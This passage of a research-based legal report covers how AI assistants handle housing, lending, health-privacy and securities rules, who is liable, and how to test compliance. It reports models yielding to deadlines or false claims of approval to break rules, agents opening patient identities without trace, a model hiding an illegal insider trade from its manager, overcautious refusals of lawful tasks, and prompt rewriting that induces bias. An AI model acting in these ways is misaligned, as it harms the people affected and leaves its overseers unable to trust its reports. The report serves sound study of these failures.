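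Over all the wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best, a spread of 46 points. But in a third of the conditions the model was allowed to use any supplier, so choosing the cheap one broke no rule. The spread is therefore a fair measure of how differently models respond to the same prompt, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often they break the law.

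The researchers next kept the neutral wording and added pressure from inside the company. When a manager had given blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of minimising costs lowered compliance even more, leaving five models at 4 percent or less. Telling the models that another company had been caught and fined raised compliance from 8 to 92 percent in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 percent in Gemini 3 Flash, while telling them that another company had escaped an audit reliably lowered it in only two models.

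Compliance was lowest under deadline pressure. With the neutral wording, a small fine and an employee who needed the toner urgently, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time. When the researchers added an order to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request", Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely, GPT-OSS-120B reached 45 percent, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at zero. Averaged over nine kinds of pressure from employees, the order raised Grok's compliance by 76 percentage points and GLM's by only 7.

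In 96 percent of the 6,743 violations the researchers classified, the model yielded, mentioning the regulation in its answer but recommending an uncertified supplier anyway. A leasing assistant could fail in the same way if a manager wrote that a vacant unit had to be filled by Friday and that voucher paperwork takes weeks.

The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen. It tested one imaginary purchase and an environmental rule, and a model may give far more weight to a ban on racial discrimination than to a certificate. Each combination ran only 25 times, so individual percentages could be off by about ten points either way. Most of the models were open-weight ones that a company might run itself, and none came from Anthropic.

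### Steering in housing advice

A 2024 audit by Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to send Black and white home seekers to areas where their own race was the majority, and sent voucher holders to areas with less opportunity. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, extended that work to seven models in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York.

The researchers ran paired tests, asking each model to recommend five zip codes for a buyer and changing only the buyer's stated race (Black, Hispanic, white or none). They then checked for steering, meaning that a model recommended zip codes more often when more of the residents shared the buyer's race. When race was the only information given about the buyer, at least one model steered for each combination of city and race. Usually only one of the seven models steered Black buyers, but more did in Los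 Angeles.

Generally, more models steered buyers who also described what they wanted, and Michael Akinwumi, one of the researchers, has warned estate agents about this. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed Black families mainly to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures. They directed Hispanic and white families, and families of no stated race, mostly to the North Side, although every family had asked for the same things. Requests about budget and commuting distance produced little steering outside Houston. Words such as "safety" and "community" leave more room for different interpretations depending on the buyer.

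The researchers also had the model work out a home seeker's priorities before it recommended anything, a remedy she could use herself. This often weakened steering for Black buyers, but it sent Hispanic buyers in New York and Houston away from Hispanic areas instead. Houston also differed from the other cities in other ways, and Samad and colleagues conclude that results from one city don't carry over to another.

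The prompts didn't include fair housing law, so the study can't show whether an instruction to follow it would have stopped the steering. The pattern looks more like a failure to recognize that the law applies than ignorance of the law. Samad and colleagues suggest that safeguards may catch an explicit mention of race but miss its influence on how the model interprets "a good place for kids".

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers ran them without internet access. Newer models may steer less, or less visibly. The audit gives a brokerage a reason to test its current model, but the brokerage can't use it to predict the results.

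### Race and religion in loan decisions

The best-known lending experiment is also old, dating from April 2024. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications, gave each one three different credit scores, and labelled each version once as coming from a Black applicant and once as coming from a white one. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for the Black applicants and suggested interest rates about 0.35 points higher. The gaps were larger for applicants with weak credit. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns.

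Bowen and colleagues then added one sentence telling the model to "use no bias". The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60 percent. The added sentence didn't mention any law, but GPT-4 Turbo had probably seen the Equal Credit Opportunity Act many times in training. When the researchers asked whether it would discriminate, it answered that it relied on objective criteria. The model evidently had the rule but didn't apply it until the prompt told it to avoid bias.

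Many banks would not show a model the applicant's race. In January 2026 slides for the same project, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) reported smaller gaps of 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates when the name was the only hint of race. Deleting the race field therefore narrows the gaps, but the name can still affect the result.

Later models don't show the same consistent penalty. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. It approved 27.27 percent of applicants with typically white names and 27.13 percent of those with typically Black names, which is no meaningful difference. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), the gap in recommended interest rates varied in size and direction from model to model, and Command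 R favoured Black applicants.

Hiring studies cover more recent models and suggest a trend away from favouring white applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares fourteen models by release date. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back white applicants 2.12 points more often than Black ones. Most of the later models slightly favoured Black applicants, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. A lender can't treat a reversed gap as a success, because ECOA also forbids favouring applicants for being Black.

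Telling a model not to discriminate does not always remove its bias. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions, including loans, and varied the person's race and sex. Both models favoured Black people, even when told not to discriminate. The researchers also compared each answer with the one the model gave without information about race or sex. For GPT-4.1, adding that information typically multiplied or divided the odds of a "yes" by about 47, and telling the model not to discriminate increased that factor to about 128.

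This finding and that of Bowen and colleagues could both be right, because Bowen's team counted approvals, while Christian and Mazor measured the model's underlying leaning. That leaning can shift a lot without changing the decision if the model was already nearly certain. Christian and Mazor also used different models and a broader set of decisions. A bank can reasonably include the instruction, as long as it tests the result with its own prompt.

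In the second study, removing race and sex from the case and sending it to a fresh copy of the model did work, because the new copy had no information about either that could bias its answer. Software in the deployment layer has to do this. It must also remove pronouns and other clues, while keeping any details the law requires the bank to consider.

Equal results can also be fragile. Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma 3's internal representations of applications with Black and white names grew increasingly different as the model processed them, even though its decisions were the same. When they artificially strengthened that difference, they could reverse nearly all decisions in some conditions. They also had another model rewrite the prompt repeatedly until Gemma disfavoured Black applicants without being openly told to. A bank whose model passes a paired test should run the test again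 if it rewrites the prompt.

A model's explanation may not reveal the problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 invented loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than otherwise identical ones. When religion changed the decision, the model gave it as a reason only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair, it treated the same level of debt as a serious obstacle for one version of the applicant and as acceptable for the other. This matters for Okamoto's results too, because a model that mentions a regulation has noticed it, but a model may also notice a regulation without mentioning it.

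### Looking at patient records

The newest sector evidence is about health and covers much more recent models. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, November 2026) tested whether medical agents open patients' identifying details when they don't need them. An agent can interpret a kidney test, for example, without knowing who the patient is. The researchers planted a distinctive string of text in each of 100 invented patient records so they could see whether an agent had opened the details and whether any of them had reached its final answer. They ran 374,000 trials with five models.

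The study compared four levels of written policy, from none to very strict. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifying details needlessly at any level. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9 percent of trials with no policy, in about 0.5 percent with the mildest policy, and never under the two stricter ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 13.8 to 96.9 percent of trials with no policy and in 1.3 to 6.7 percent under the strictest. A written rule made a very large difference here, unlike the articles of EU law in Gemini's prompt.

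Of the sector studies, this one best separates the three failures because it varies both the rule and the pressure. GPT-5.5 mostly needed to be told the rule. The other three models also followed the written policies when a user just asked for help with the task, opening the details needlessly in at most 1.3 percent of those trials. That rate rose to between 43 and 76 percent when the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had already approved the access. These three models could apply the rule they were given, but they yielded to a false claim of authority.

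A hospital that checks only what its assistant writes would miss most of these needless look-ups. Under the strictest policy, between 48 and 93 percent of the needless look-ups by those three models left no trace in the answer. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a gate, a separate check that decides, before the software opens the identifying details, whether the task needs them. The gate cut hidden look-ups from 3.7 percent of trials to almost none when tested with DeepSeek's requests. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers gave it the same test of necessity that they had used to label the tasks, but a hospital that knows what each of its tools is for could write a similar rule.

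The policy in these tests is also stricter than HIPAA, whose "minimum necessary" standard doesn't apply to treatment. A hospital may have good reason to forbid needless look-ups during treatment even when they may be legal.

A model can also miss that a privacy rule applies. In one example from *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), a model had a patient's record and a data policy. When a user asked it to pull up what it had, it refused and revealed none of nine personal details. When the researchers changed one sentence of the prompt so that the recipient was another AI agent, it revealed all nine, although the policy was the same and nobody had pressured it. One pair of answers can't show how common this is, but a clinic whose assistant passes messages to billing or scheduling software should test those hand-overs as well as its conversations with patients.

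*AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents protect obvious identifiers, such as credit card numbers, far better than personal details whose sensitivity depends on the context. In its opening example, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra used emails and documents to write an update about a job candidate and included information that didn't belong there. A clinic's agent might make a similar mistake by naming the specialist in an appointment reminder.

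Deliberate attacks are harder to resist. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used other AI agents to provoke privacy violations. An instruction to follow HIPAA and the GDPR reduced the violations but didn't end them.

### Investment advice

In the closest securities experiment, from 2024, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn made GPT-4 an autonomous trader under pressure from its manager to perform. Okamoto and colleagues recount that it gave in to the pressure, made an illegal trade on inside information, and then hid its reasons from the manager. Strong prohibitions in the system prompt made the deception less common but did not end it. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4.

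It has little bearing on the line in *Lowe* between general comment and personal advice. None of the studies above tests whether a model keeps to general comment when its deployer isn't registered. A useful test would give a model the rule and then present the 58-year-old customer with two thirds of her savings in her employer's stock. In one version she would ask how diversification works, and in another whether to sell. In a third she would also ask whether to sell, but add that the market closes in twenty minutes and her broker isn't answering.

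If models behave as they did with the toner, the last version would produce the most unlicensed advice. That is only a guess, and it may be wrong because developers have trained their models far more on financial questions than on environmental certificates. Testers should also check whether the advice is suitable for her, because a registered broker can satisfy the licensing rule and still recommend something reckless.

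### Refusing what the law allows

Most of these experiments wouldn't count an unnecessary refusal against a model. Lichkovski and colleagues discarded trials in which the model didn't use the tool. Okamoto and colleagues excluded answers that named no supplier, which made up as much as 12.7 percent of a model's answers. Both teams had sensible reasons, but a deployer who reads only the compliance figures could choose the least useful model.

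Lee and colleagues tested for this error by including tasks that required the patient's identity. Claude Opus 4.8 never looked up an identity when it shouldn't have, but under the second-strictest policy it skipped 15.4 percent of the look-ups it needed. In a hospital, that could mean a letter with no name on it or a delay while a nurse finds the record. The gates made fewer of these mistakes. DeepSeek wrongly blocked 1.3 percent of the necessary requests when it checked its own, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly blocked 0.6 percent when it checked DeepSeek's.

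For housing, the clearest example is still Zillow's 2024 prompt, which made a model refuse to help someone find a home with accessible features. A model could cause similar trouble by deleting every mention of age from listings, which would stop a lawful community for people aged 62 and over from saying whom it admits. In lending, a bank can still turn down a 16-year-old who is too young to sign a binding contract, despite the ban on age discrimination.

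Testers can address this by pairing each unlawful request with a similar lawful one. For example, they could ask for a listing that excludes children from an ordinary apartment, then for the same listing in a community for people over 62. A model that follows housing law would refuse only the first request, whereas one that has just learned to avoid the topic would refuse both. Writing both listings would show that the model hasn't learned the rule.

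### What the results mean for each view

These experiments weaken one argument for leaving local law to the deployer. If other models resemble Gemini 2.5 Flash, a brokerage that pastes Ohio's housing statute into its system prompt may change the assistant's behaviour very little. But a direct rule about which records to open changed GPT-5.5's behaviour almost completely. Although the models and tasks differed as well as the wording, the comparison supports having a lawyer turn the statute into a plain instruction for the job at hand, such as "offer voucher holders a viewing on the same terms as anyone else".

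Okamoto's results also suggest that the instruction should be a command and should leave out the size of the fine and the odds of getting caught. A bank's lawyers may need those figures to decide how much risk to take, but its assistant doesn't. Deployers can also use the gate or the blinded copy, which both worked better than telling the model to follow the rule because they didn't depend on the model resisting anyone.

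Supporters of trained-in duties can point to the differences between models. With identical prompts, one model followed the purchasing rule about twice as often as another, and Claude Opus 4.8 left patients' identities alone even with no policy. A deployer can't close such gaps with a prompt, as GLM's gain of 7 points shows. Deadlines and false claims of approval also come up daily in business, so training a model to resist them would be more useful than teaching it any single statute.

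The experiments don't show that training in the law is why some models did better than others. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply with the purchasing rule. The training experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* reduced blackmail and sabotage, but someone would have to repeat them in a scenario with a leasing manager and a deadline to learn whether the training also helps there.

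The evidence best supports dividing the duties between developer and deployer, because the same instruction greatly changed one model's behavior and barely changed another's. Neither party can predict the result from its own part of the system. The developer can measure how a model responds to urgency, false authority and neutral wording, and share the results with its customers. The deployer can test the finished assistant with its own prompt and tools and, for housing, in its own city. The landlord with six apartments won't run any of these tests, so he needs his software supplier to run them and show him the results before he picks a model.

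## Whom courts and regulators have held responsible

If a landlord's AI assistant unlawfully turns a family away, the family can try to sue the landlord, the company that sold the software, or the developer of the underlying model. So far, most rulings and settlements have involved website chatbots, programs that score applicants, and other systems simpler than a general-purpose assistant. Many of the disputes ended in settlements, in which a company pays or changes its practices without a court deciding whether it broke the law.

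### Is a business bound by its assistant's words?

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund part of the fare, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

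In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision dated 14 February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly against the airline. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

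The decision is well known but narrow. As Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court and does not bind judges elsewhere. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. He ordered compensation for a careless statement and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract.

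A dispute in Raleigh, North Carolina, raises the contract question. Laura Mack owed Colony Townhome Apartments $3,934.17 in rent. On 8 November 2026 she received an email, signed in the complex's name, asking when she could pay. She proposed the end of the month and received a reply that 30 November "works". An eviction notice followed on 16 November, and she lost her home on 19 November. *Was a Raleigh tenant evicted because an AI assistant approved her late* (Sarnowski, 2026) also gives the latter date.

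*Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the local broadcaster WRAL broke the story and examined the emails, so their wording is fairly well established. It is still unclear who wrote them. Mack says a leasing agent told her that the complex's AI agent, Olivia, had written them and had granted the extension by mistake. The complex told residents in December 2025 that Olivia could handle questions about rent and maintenance. Olivia's messages normally carry a label identifying them as AI, but these emails had none, and one mentioned a hole in Mack's bathroom ceiling.

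The complex had not publicly confirmed the leasing agent's explanation or said whether Olivia had authority to approve extensions, according to *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026), a personal newsletter that relays WRAL's reporting. A spokesperson said on 20 November that the owners were gathering information. Mack went to the Wake County courthouse on the day of the eviction but couldn't stop it. *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) described her on 2 December as still fighting. None of these reports mentions a ruling on whether the email bound the landlord.

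The landlord probably can't win just by showing that software wrote the email. North Carolina has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a person and an automated program can form a contract even if no human reviews the program's messages. Ordinary contract law may be a bigger obstacle for Mack, because a promise to wait for money already owed usually isn't binding unless the debtor gives something new in return. Mack could still argue that she relied on the promise or that the landlord had waived his right to earlier payment.

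The dates also suggest that the eviction case was already under way when the email arrived. North Carolina tenants normally have ten days to appeal after a magistrate orders an eviction, so a removal on 19 November implies an order by about 9 November. If so, the assistant was offering more time to pay while its deployer was pursuing the eviction in court. A landlord could prevent this by not letting the assistant agree to payment dates, however a court rules on Mack's email.

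A tenant would not need a contract to sue for discrimination. The US Supreme Court held in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003) that a company is liable under the Fair Housing Act for discrimination by its employees and agents acting within their authority. A computer program can't strictly be an agent because it isn't a legal person, but American law generally treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. A landlord whose assistant falsely told a mother that an apartment was taken would have little chance of avoiding liability by blaming the software.

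### Can the software vendor be liable?

In 2021 a management company in Massachusetts rejected a rental application from Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, because of her score from a company called SafeRent. The management company told her that it accepted no appeals and couldn't override the result. She and others sued in federal court in 2022. They argued that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent and didn't account for vouchers, which pay much of the rent.

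SafeRent argued that it wasn't a landlord and didn't make the decisions, but in July 2023 the judge in *Louis v. SafeRent* allowed the Fair Housing Act claim to proceed. The parties settled for about $2.3 million before any court decided whether SafeRent's score was discriminatory, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to limit its scoring of voucher holders for five years and to have any new score for them independently validated.

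The same company, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, won a Connecticut lawsuit over a different product. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident left him with a traumatic brain injury. Her property manager, WinnResidential, rejected him after CoreLogic's screening program, CrimSAFE, returned "Record(s) Found". The record was a pending shoplifting charge, which was later withdrawn. Arroyo sued CoreLogic, arguing that screening by criminal history disproportionately excluded Hispanic applicants.

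After a ten-day trial, the district court ruled in July 2023 that the Fair Housing Act didn't apply to CoreLogic. The U.S. Department of Justice disagreed in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed that November. According to Law360's *Tenant Screener Can Be Liable Under FHA, Feds Tell 2nd Circ* (2023), the brief argued that a screening company can violate the Act even if it makes no rental decisions, but did not explicitly argue that the plaintiffs should have won.

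In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Second Circuit agreed that a company that isn't a landlord can be liable if it makes housing unavailable, because the Act excludes no class of defendant. But the court still ruled for CoreLogic. It held that the plaintiff must show a direct connection between the company's conduct and the harm, and that foreseeability isn't enough. Supplying the program was too remote a cause because WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted and how many years to look back, and had made the final decision.

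Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. This resembles the argument that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should be responsible for preventing it. The Second Circuit rejected Arroyo's argument because federal law allows companies to report such records within certain limits, and because a duty to restrict them would extend liability too far along the causal chain.

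The two cases came out differently partly because SafeRent allegedly chose what went into its score and how much each factor counted, while CrimSAFE filtered records by settings the landlord controlled. A general-purpose model can do either job. If a landlord tells it to list the applicants who don't have full-time work, it works much like CrimSAFE. If he gives it forty applications and asks for the five best tenants, the criteria have to come from the model, and a claim against its supplier becomes more plausible.

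The line is less clear in practice than the Second Circuit suggested. WinnResidential had told a state commission that it didn't know the details behind its rejections because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. Its on-site staff saw only that a record existed. They didn't follow the report's instruction to check whether the record was relevant before telling Arroyo that her son had been denied. The court attributed this to WinnResidential, which had chosen to hide the full reports from its staff.

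A separate part of the ruling makes such cases harder to bring. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center had sued alongside Arroyo, but the court held that it lacked standing because an advocacy group can't create an injury by spending money to oppose a practice. Rejected applicants can still sue, but one applicant rarely sees enough other applications to notice a pattern. A group may still have standing if a company directly disrupts its counselling services, under a 1982 Supreme Court decision in a case where an apartment owner gave a group false information.

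### The vendor as its customer's agent

Employment law offers another way to hold a vendor responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. The rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, in federal court in California. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but found it plausible that Workday was its customers' "agent".

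Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, defines an employer to include "any agent" of one, and the law on age discrimination has a similar provision. If an employer hands a vendor the job of rejecting applicants, the vendor can therefore be directly liable as the employer's agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims against Workday to proceed on this theory and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to remove everyone over forty, which would not be an agent because it takes no part in the decision.

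*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) gives the fullest defence of this theory. Under the common law, an agent agrees to act on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control. Control is hard to establish here because an employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise each rejection. Chang answers that a client doesn't direct a professional's every judgment either, and that agency depends on the right to control. On this view, an employer keeps that right if it can turn off features, audit the results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract.

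Responsibility is harder to assign when software only recommends. Chang would ask whether recruiters consider the recommendation or nearly always follow it. A company that almost never overrides a ranking has in practice delegated the decision, even if its contract assigns the decision to a person. CoreLogic might have fared worse under that test than under the Second Circuit's, since the leasing staff who rejected Mikhail Arroyo saw only CrimSAFE's result. CoreLogic's defenders could reply that the staff were applying their own employer's criteria, which is why the court found that WinnResidential was not a mere conduit.

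Chang finds it significant that Judge Lin, California's civil rights regulators and Mobley's lawyers have all arrived at the same principle. California's October 2025 rules are good evidence, because they define an agent as someone who exercises a function "traditionally exercised by the employer", including through automated systems. But the agreement of Mobley's lawyers adds little, since they had every reason to repeat the reasoning that had allowed their case to proceed.

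Nobody has yet proved that Workday discriminated. In May 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or older, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that Mobley's request to represent a wider class was still pending. In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday argued that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. In March it asked for permission to appeal that question early. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, within the next few years.

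The theory is harder to apply to housing or lending. The Fair Housing Act does not define landlords to include their agents, though it covers anyone who makes a home unavailable. In lending, Regulation B defines a creditor as a person who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms. A vendor whose model effectively approves loans might therefore be a creditor even if it is not the lender's agent.

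The agency theory would be even harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. An agent must accept the task, and a developer whose usage policy forbids unreviewed housing decisions can argue that it agreed only to supply text. A court that gave more weight to practice than to contract terms might reject that argument if the developer had also marketed the model for choosing tenants. In Chang's view, the theory does not cover a developer that publishes open weights, because a company that runs the model itself has delegated nothing to the developer.

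Chang disputes critics' claim that vendor liability would cripple the software industry, arguing that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced agency liability for decades and that vendors and customers can divide the cost by contract. This is reasonable for Workday and a large employer, but less reassuring for a landlord with six apartments, who has to accept the indemnity his supplier offers.

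### Does a lender answer for its model?

Massachusetts treated a lender as responsible for its model in July 2025, when the state attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI underwriting models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and allegedly sent refusal notices with inaccurate reasons.

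Earnest settled without admitting it had broken the law, and promised to test its models, keep written policies on their use and report to the state. The settlement is mainly useful to other lenders for showing what a state expects. It also covers disparate impact and inaccurate refusal notices, two problems that a bank's assistant could create. Renting a model would not give a bank a better defence, because the lending rules apply to the creditor regardless of who built the software.

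The July 2026 federal rule makes a similar federal case based on disparate impact unlikely for now. The later lending disputes, over that rule and over Wells Fargo's programme for minority homebuyers, don't concern an AI model.

In a newer lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, job applicants are suing a vendor under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act imposes duties directly on companies that compile reports on people, so the applicants don't have to prove that Eightfold acted as an employer's agent. Tenant-screening companies have the same duties, but the Act covers accuracy and access to files, so it can't replace a discrimination claim. Arroyo also sued under the Act, because CoreLogic wouldn't send her Mikhail's file. She won $1,000 and punitive damages at trial, but lost them on appeal because her proof that she was his conservator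 lacked a visible court seal.

In securities and health care, regulators have acted against companies they accused of making false claims about AI. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. That September, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, over claims about the software's accuracy. Pieces denied wrongdoing. None of these cases was about an assistant that gave unlicensed advice or opened the wrong patient's file.

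### Can the developer of a general model be reached?

A developer facing a claim over discriminatory text might rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating a website or similar service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover information that the company is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

Two appeals courts applied Section 230 to housing advertisements in 2008. The Seventh Circuit held that Craigslist was not liable for discriminatory ads that its users had written. A few weeks later, in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com*, an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the roommate-matching site's questions about protected characteristics, or its use of the answers to filter matches, because the site had written the questions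 and required users to answer them. Section 230 did protect the site's open text box, where users could write whatever they liked. Roommates.com eventually won the case, after the 2012 ruling that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.

The 2008 test is whether the company contributed materially to what made the content illegal. If a landlord types "no children" and an assistant only corrects his spelling, the developer is in much the same position as Craigslist. If he asks for a cheerful listing for a quiet building and the model adds "ideal for a couple without children", the illegal words came from the model. The developer then has the weaker case under the statute's wording, because no other person wrote that sentence about that apartment, though it could argue that the model merely recombines what other people have written.

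A request for a listing that excludes children falls in between, because the model wrote the listing but the illegal idea came from the landlord. The landlord might claim Section 230 protection himself, since the law covers users as well as providers, and argue that the developer's model wrote the listing. That defense should fail if he asked for the exclusion and chose to publish the listing.

Courts haven't settled how Section 230 applies to generated text, and the best-known chatbot cases concerned other questions. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT gave a journalist false accusations about a radio host, which the journalist recognised as untrue within about ninety minutes. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under defamation law on 19 May 2025. Chang reads the case as consistent with the agency theory, since the journalist chose the prompt and judged the answer himself. The same month, a federal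 judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app. The parties later settled.

Section 230 would also be irrelevant in many cases under sector-specific laws. It concerns liability for publishing, so it wouldn't obviously protect a company whose model ranked tenants, set a deposit or opened a patient's record.

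Regulators can more easily hold a developer responsible for its own conduct. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data in ChatGPT, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

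A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not announced a finding against either company. A finding that a developer broke its privacy promises could help the woman in Columbus who uploaded her blood test, but it wouldn't make the developer responsible for a clinic's failure to sign a business associate agreement.

### The gap above the vendor

As of early December 2026, no reported decision holds the developer of a general-purpose model liable for a deployer's breach of a housing, lending, health privacy or securities rule. Developers could still be held liable. The Second Circuit refused to exclude any class of company from the Fair Housing Act, and Judge Lin's reasoning depends on what the software does, regardless of what its maker calls itself.

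Courts and regulators have mostly placed responsibility on the company that dealt with the customer or chose the criteria. Arroyo lost against CoreLogic but got a settlement from WinnResidential. This pattern gives deployers a good reason to be careful, but it puts little pressure on a developer to fix a fault that appears in thousands of products. Settlements add to the problem because they leave other companies without a ruling on what counts as a discriminatory score or an adequate test.

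A developer would be most exposed to liability if it had marketed its model for choosing tenants, the model had used its own criteria, and landlords had almost always followed its rankings. To prove the last point, a rejected applicant would need records of how often landlords overruled the model, which belong to the landlords and their suppliers.

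## How compliance can be checked

Suppose a bank in Ohio uses an assistant to answer questions about personal loans and collect applications, and a separate scoring formula decides who gets a loan. A refused applicant may want to know whether the bank followed the rules in her case. A bank examiner may want to know how often the assistant breaks a rule, and a civil rights group may want to know whether it treats Black and white customers alike.

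The bank can answer the applicant with records of what she wrote, what the assistant replied, which rules applied that day and when the bank sent its letter. Evidence that thousands of other conversations were lawful wouldn't help her. The examiner needs a count of violations in a sample that resembles the bank's real traffic, so one good transcript is almost useless to him. The civil rights group needs comparisons between groups of applicants, because an assistant can discourage one group more than another without writing a sentence that looks illegal.

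### Paired tests, from apartments to prompts

Fair housing groups developed the standard comparison for detecting discrimination decades before chatbots existed. They send two people with matching incomes, jobs and housing needs to ask the same agent about the same apartment. The two differ in one protected characteristic, such as race, and each records what the agent offered.

In 1978 Havens Realty told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, that it had no apartments available near Richmond, Virginia, but told a white tester that it did. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue even though she had never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives any person a right to truthful information about available homes. Someone who asked a landlord's chatbot the same question would probably have that right too. It is less clear who could sue if a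 script sent 3,000 enquiries under invented names.

HUD ran more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas for its 2012 national study. Agents rarely refused to meet anyone, but they mentioned 11.4 percent fewer homes to Black renters than to equally qualified white ones, a difference that a Black renter could not have noticed on her own.

In a paired test of an assistant, the tester writes one enquiry, changes a single detail and sends each version in a new conversation. The comparison is cleaner than with a human agent, who might rent out the apartment between the two visits. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so a difference within one pair may be due to chance. The tester should decide beforehand what to compare, such as whether the assistant invites the customer to apply and which interest rate it mentions. If the test uses names to signal race, it should include many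 names for each group, because a single name can also suggest age or class.

Paired tests rarely reveal a disparate impact. Under a rule that rejects applicants without a full-time job, a disabled tester and a non-disabled one would get the same answer, because both claim the same job. Identical answers can also be wrong if one tester has an assistance dog, since the law may require an exception to a no-pets rule.

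### How many tests are enough

Suppose the bank's assistant discourages 10 percent of white customers and 12 percent of Black customers from applying. The usual formula for the number of prompts needed in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

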